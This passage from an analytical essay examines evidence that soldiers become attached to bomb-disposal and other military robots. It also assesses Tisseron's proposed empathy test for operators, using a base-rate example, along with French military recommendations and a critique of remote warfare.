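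Kolb came closest to showing that attachment changes what soldiers do with the 16 people who had named, promoted and decorated their robots. Of these, 88% wanted a damaged robot repaired, while only 20% wanted their least-liked teammate back after treatment for a wound. Kolb suggests that a few soldiers might favour their robot over a human being, but acknowledges that 16 people are too few to show that. Not wanting a disliked teammate back also doesn't show that a soldier would send him into the cave.

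Earlier experiments had mostly measured empathy at the end of a trial. *Band of brothers and bolts* (Wen, Stewart, Billinghurst and colleagues, 2018) instead tracked participants' actions throughout a simulated task, to see whether empathy for a robot companion was a passing reaction or changed their behaviour. It changed their behaviour enough that it could affect their ability to complete the mission. The result is usually quoted as people being 12% less willing to endanger a personified robot, but the paper's abstract gives no number and describes the results as preliminary.

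This is the best evidence for the third claim, and a stronger kind of evidence than interviews with soldiers. It shows that feelings for a robot can change a decision, but not that they would when the alternative is to risk a person, because in a simulation nobody has to put on the bomb suit if the robot stays behind. For Carpenter's and Kolb's soldiers, the risk to a person nearly always decided the matter.

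When the University of South Australia (2019) announced the work, it said that robots must be accepted as teammates before they can be fully integrated into a team with humans. If acceptance brings the kind of empathy that Wen and colleagues produced, the army gets a better team, but one that is slower to risk the robot.

### Newer robots, newer wars

The soldiers in these dissertations were talking about the teleoperated robots of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. In 2013, Carpenter wondered what would happen when robots looked more like people or animals. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) gives a small part of the answer. In the study, 113 American undergraduates sorted pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures of two Army scout robots, a tracked vehicle and the four-legged, doglike Spot, as fast as they could. They were about 60 milliseconds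 faster when Spot shared a key with the pleasant words than when the tracked robot did, which suggests an automatic preference for Spot.

The participants' answers to two questionnaires about robots in general did not predict this preference. This gives some reason to doubt that Carpenter's and Kolb's methods could detect everything, since people may have leanings they don't report. But the questionnaires didn't ask about these two robots, and the participants were students, averaging under 19 years old, who looked at photographs and had nothing to lose and no decision to make. The test also measures only a preference for one robot over the other, so it doesn't show that anyone disliked the tracked one. If the result holds for soldiers, they would start out slightly more inclined to personify the dog-like robot, but whether this leads to grief or hesitation is still unknown.

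Other recent research has used longer contact with robots instead of photographs. Researchers have sent West Point cadets on a practice raid with a four-legged robot to study how their view of it related to trust. They have also had 62 American cadets work with a robotic teammate for three months to study its influence on their moral judgement. Whether a soldier would protect the robot is a different question, but attachment is better studied with a robot that people trust for months than in a laboratory session.

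Nobody seems to have published interviews or a survey of robot crews in Ukraine comparable to Carpenter's or Kolb's. The war there ought to provide the best evidence, because ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded as well as handling explosives, so some soldiers owe their lives to one. Stories about individual robots would have the same weaknesses as those from Iraq. It would be more useful to compare similar missions and see whether crews kept robots they had named behind more often than robots they hadn't, with a person going instead.

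## What did Tisseron propose for military and working robots?

Tisseron proposed a test to help armies identify operators who would grow too attached to their robots, but he doesn't seem to have finished it. He also suggested safeguards for robots in homes and hospitals, such as transparent casings and school lessons in taking robots apart. Most of these would make little difference to a bomb-disposal team.

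### The empathy test

The idea goes back to his chapter for military readers, whose French title begins "Tester l'empathie des combattants pour les robots" (TEPR). Marec (2015), in *Réflexions sur la robotique militaire*, lists it as pages 213 to 231 of *La guerre robotisée*, so Tisseron correctly dated the French version to 2012. Jean-Pierre Marec, an armaments engineer, wrote the report for the Académie des technologies and presented it in July 2013, almost three years before the academy elected Tisseron.

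Marec bases the part of his conclusion about taking empathy into account on Tisseron's chapter. He argues that a soldier who risks his life for a robot defeats its purpose, so an army should keep robots away from people who are liable to form too strong a bond with them. He adds that a test could measure "this risk of attachment and its consequences". Vernay quotes almost the same words from Tisseron's 2015 book, so the phrase is probably Tisseron's.

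In an undated interview with Université de Paris (Université Paris Cité's name from 2019 to 2022), Tisseron gave a more everyday reason. He said a machine becomes harder to command or replace once empathy for it passes a certain point. By then he wanted the test to find the people best suited to using robots in general, not only soldiers.

A test of empathy would not identify people who take the same risks for other reasons. Marec notes that a treasure hunter who risks his life for a robot because he needs it as a tool is a different case. A soldier who needs the robot to deal with the next bomb is also a different case.

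The obvious tool for such a test is the Questionnaire on Empathy and Auto-empathy (QEAE), which Tisseron was developing with Tordo from his four-dimensional model of empathy. They designed it to be adaptable to robots and avatars. Tisseron and colleagues planned to use it first on civilians, in one study of the general public and another, with partners in France and Japan, of elderly people with humanoid robot assistants. They don't mention testing soldiers with it, or say what score would make someone unfit to operate a robot.

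They wrote that the validation "must be completed by July 2014", although the journal accepted their paper that October. In the 2015 book, Tisseron was still preparing his attachment test, and in the university interview he was still "trying to create" one. None of these texts reports that the validation was completed or that an army used the test.

### Whom would it catch?

Marec says an army should look for soldiers who can treat a robot as a teammate while it protects them, but as a heap of "sheet metal and silicon" when it is in danger and they feel the urge to protect it. He wonders whether such soldiers will ever exist. Carpenter's interviews suggest that they already did, since Brady coaxed his TALON but would still have risked it to spare a person from harm.

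This is a problem for the test, because a questionnaire that measures how much empathy people feel might well exclude Brady. He only needs to be able to set the feeling aside when he has to, and asking him may not be a good way to find out whether he can. Candidates who want the job could also guess the right answers. Many of Kolb's respondents guessed what he was studying, even though they had no job at stake.

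Even a fairly accurate test could flag more operators wrongly than correctly. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 operators would take undue risks for a robot, though nobody knows the real figure. If the test caught 8 of these 10 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 990, about 99 of the 107 operators flagged would be flagged wrongly.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take undue risks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
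| Would not | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The test flags 107 people, of whom only 8, or about 7%, are true cases. Dismissing everyone flagged would cut the share of risky operators from 1% to about 0.2%, but the army would lose 99 sound operators to remove 8 risky ones. For half of the flagged people to be true cases, the test could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the 990 sound operators, or 0.8%, which would be hard to achieve with a questionnaire about feelings. It would make more sense for instructors to watch flagged operators closely in training than to dismiss them because of a score.

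If such operators are rare, the test is also hard to validate. Researchers would have to show that people with high scores take more risks, which requires a fair number of people who have taken such risks. Carpenter found none among her 23 interviewees. If the rate were 1%, Kolb's 57 Army EOD technicians would probably have included one at most. A simulation with a personified robot, like the one the University of South Australia announced, could supply more cases, but the participants would not be in real danger.

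### Four risks and a rule

In his 2018 column for the Swiss newspaper Le Temps, Tisseron set the soldier's problem among four risks that robots bring:

1. We may forget that there is a programmer behind a robot that seems autonomous, and entrust more and more information to companies. He compared this to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which tens of millions of Americans received political advertisements tailored to their personalities.
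2. Our inner lives may become poorer. Robots have simplified facial expressions, which we may start to copy, and they respond to us on the basis of our past choices.
3. A user may risk his life for a replaceable machine because he believes that it can suffer.
4. We may come to prefer predictable robots to unpredictable people, and to expect people to be as available and reliable as robots.

Only the third risk resembles anything in the soldiers' stories. The others mostly require a robot that has a face, talks to its operator or collects the operator's personal data, and a PackBot does none of these things.

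Tisseron's first proposal is that robots should replace people only in tasks that involve no dealings with other people, especially dangerous, dirty and repetitive ones. Where the work involves a human relationship, as in care, he says the robot must remain "a tool like any other" and help a professional do the job better. The first part of this proposal is close to the American military formula "dull, dirty and dangerous", which Coste and Taravella (2012), in *Relation homme-robot*, date to the years after the Cold War.

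Bomb disposal is an ideal job for a robot under this rule, but soldiers became attached to the robots that did it, so the rule doesn't protect against the third risk. It probably wasn't meant to, since its main purpose is to keep people in charge of caring for other people.

The rule is also unclear about jobs that involve both danger and care. Coste and Taravella mention BEAR, a robot stretcher-bearer, and expect the very human look of some prototypes to arouse empathy. Fetching a wounded soldier under fire is very dangerous, but it is also caring for a patient. If the robot must only assist a professional, a medic has to go with it and face the same danger.

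### Safeguards that a PackBot already has

Tisseron's other safeguards are meant to remind people that a robot is a machine. In the university interview he suggested transparent casings that would show the works inside. This is a sensible idea for a companion robot with a moulded smile, though he offered no evidence that it would weaken anyone's attachment. A PackBot's works are already in plain view, and the technician who carried Scooby-Doo into the repair shop in a box still wanted it back after seeing its insides.

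Tisseron also wanted users to know how to unplug their robots, and in the column he asked for technical measures to make switching them off easier. An off switch matters more for a robot that listens all day and stays connected to its manufacturer than for a PackBot, which does almost nothing unless its operator is steering it.

Tisseron proposed banning advertisements that present robots as having emotions. According to Vernay, he quotes an example in his book from the head of SoftBank, who launched the humanoid robot Pepper as the first robot "with a heart". He also attacks a research project whose slogan was that the emotional robot has empathy. Tisseron called this slogan a poison because it encourages people to confuse humans with machines and to forget that an "empathetic" robot may be spying on its owner.

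Soldiers didn't become attached to their robots through advertisements of this kind. Coste and Taravella cite an article by the researcher Roderick, who argued that the American media had made a fetish of bomb-disposal robots by presenting them as "life-saving devices". But a ban on false claims about emotions wouldn't cover that phrase, because it is true.

Finally, Tisseron wanted children to learn programming from primary school onwards, and to build robots and take them apart. Of all his safeguards, this one seems the most likely to help with the third risk as he described it, since someone who has rebuilt a robot is unlikely to think that it feels pain. But people can become attached to a robot without believing that it feels pain. Carpenter's interviewees already knew that their robots were machines, so they would have learned little from such lessons.

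### Managing the bond instead

French military researchers considered the problem at about the same time as Tisseron and mostly recommended changes to how teams use robots. Coste and Taravella wrote their study for IRSEM, the defence ministry's strategic research institute, but the study does not represent the ministry's official position. In a passage headed "my robot, my best friend", they acknowledged that nobody had yet studied such relationships scientifically among operators of military robots. They relied on Garreau's article in The Washington Post for evidence and cited Tisseron for the idea that our relations with avatars foreshadow those with robots.

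One report in the article deserves more attention than the medals. Some soldiers who received a new robot used it for spare parts to repair the old one, because they wanted to carry on with "their" robot. This goes further than refusing a replacement, though Coste and Taravella give no names or units.

The recommendations appear in the version of *Relation homme-robot* that Martinez, Coste and Taravella (2012) delivered in January, three months before IRSEM published the study. They warn that too personal a relationship with a robot could traumatise an operator if something happened to it, or lead him to take reckless risks to rescue it. Unlike Marec, they immediately qualify this warning, arguing that the relationship's first effects are good because it helps soldiers accept the machine and gives the operator confidence. To limit the harm, they advise armies not to assign a robot to one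 person, to rotate robots between teams, and to avoid making them look like people or animals.

They also discuss how to select operators. They ask for people who can reconstruct the real scene from a screen and who like new technology, and they recommend developing psychological and cognitive tests for these aptitudes. They do not mention empathy or propose a test like Tisseron's.

Marec agrees that a robot should not belong to one soldier, but would give it to a team. He accepts that dog handlers work differently, and observes that a dog is generally less exposed to danger. Sharing a robot within a team may not prevent attachment, since the whole team of the robot Scooby-Doo was reportedly upset when a bomb destroyed it. Rotating robots between teams would probably limit attachment more, but operators would have to keep learning a new robot's quirks, which could make them slower and perhaps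 less safe. Rotation is also the opposite of what the Army's repair shops did.

The two studies disagree more about appearance. Marec thinks that robots with a vaguely human look and reassuring movements, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, would win soldiers' trust, as long as the likeness doesn't go too far. To prevent excessive attachment, he suggests modelling robots on insects rather than pets, which would be too endearing. But he also mentions that a colonel stopped the test of a mine-clearing robot shaped like a stick insect, calling the test "inhumane".

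In a 2016 talk on his report, also titled *Réflexions sur la robotique militaire*, Marec noted that designers of military ground robots had so far avoided human forms. They used animal shapes or, as with the PackBot, ordinary tracked vehicles, probably for stability and mobility on rough ground. An army that chose the plainest shape would therefore end up with a robot much like the PackBot.

Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer and one of the editors of *La guerre robotisée*, returned to soldiers' feelings about robots in his 2022 CREC paper on infantry, which does not list Tisseron's chapter among its references. He thinks a robot that helps protect soldiers can give them confidence and the sense that they are not facing danger alone. He describes it as a machine that "risks its life" in the soldier's place.

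But he thinks this confidence depends partly on people. A soldier will trust a teleoperated robot to protect him if he knows the operator is a comrade fighting alongside him, but not if the operator is too far away to share the danger. If he is right, some of what looks like a bond with the robot is trust in its operator. This would apply to the operator's teammates, but hardly to the operator himself.

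De Boisboissel worries more about dependence on the robot than about affection for it. He writes that infantry in exercises often keep turning round to check that the robot is following, and that the whole unit slows to its pace. He thinks soldiers must learn to cope with losing a robot, and that they can learn this only by training both with and without it. This may be the most useful suggestion for a bomb-disposal team, because such training prepares everyone for the loss, however fond of the robot they are, and doesn't require anyone to identify the 8 risky operators among 107.

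### The people outside the team

The proposals so far mostly protect soldiers and their missions. In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, an essay for a research programme at Utrecht University, Hoijtink and Tröstl ask about the people subjected to remote war, which relies on drones, air strikes and local allies instead of large numbers of troops. They don't discuss Tisseron, but their objection applies to anyone who worries only about soldiers' bonds with robots.

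They point out that soldiers have decorated robots and held funerals for them in wars that encourage moral distance from the local people who are killed. They argue that the two are connected because treating a robot as a comrade gives soldiers a sense of control and belonging, which makes war more bearable and therefore easier to wage. This argument builds on Carol Cohn's research into how abstract language served a similar purpose for defence strategists during the Cold War.

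The contrast Hoijtink and Tröstl describe is real, but it fits armed drones better than a PackBot. A robot that disarms a roadside bomb may save civilians who drive past as well as soldiers. They also give no evidence that soldiers who care about a robot care less about civilians. Some people could just as easily be readier to feel for everyone. Adding a local civilian to Kolb's questions about robots and teammates would begin to test the idea.

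Hoijtink and Tröstl suggest that the unease these stories cause could help people criticise remote war, if critics point out how soldiers care for robots and how little care civilians receive. Four former American drone operators made a similar criticism in a 2015 open letter, which condemned an institutional culture that they called callous to the death of children and other innocents.

This objection is weaker against Tisseron than it might seem, because attachment to robots is only the last of four concerns about empathy in robotic warfare that Marec credits to him. Two of the others are that distant officers with live pictures may direct soldiers in such detail that the soldiers feel like robots themselves, and that drone operators may work together by chat without ever meeting. Marec recommends that these operators meet in person, as some groups of online gamers do.

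The first concern is the local population. An army that sends only machines looks like the extension of a society that has lost its soul, whereas one that risks its own soldiers shows that it has serious reasons for being there. Marec concludes that the army needs enough soldiers on the ground to form relationships with the inhabitants, who will then feel that it regards them as human beings. He also thinks it wise to leave every decision to fire to a human operator. But he presents these measures as ways to win local support, so the inhabitants' feelings matter here mainly because they help the mission.
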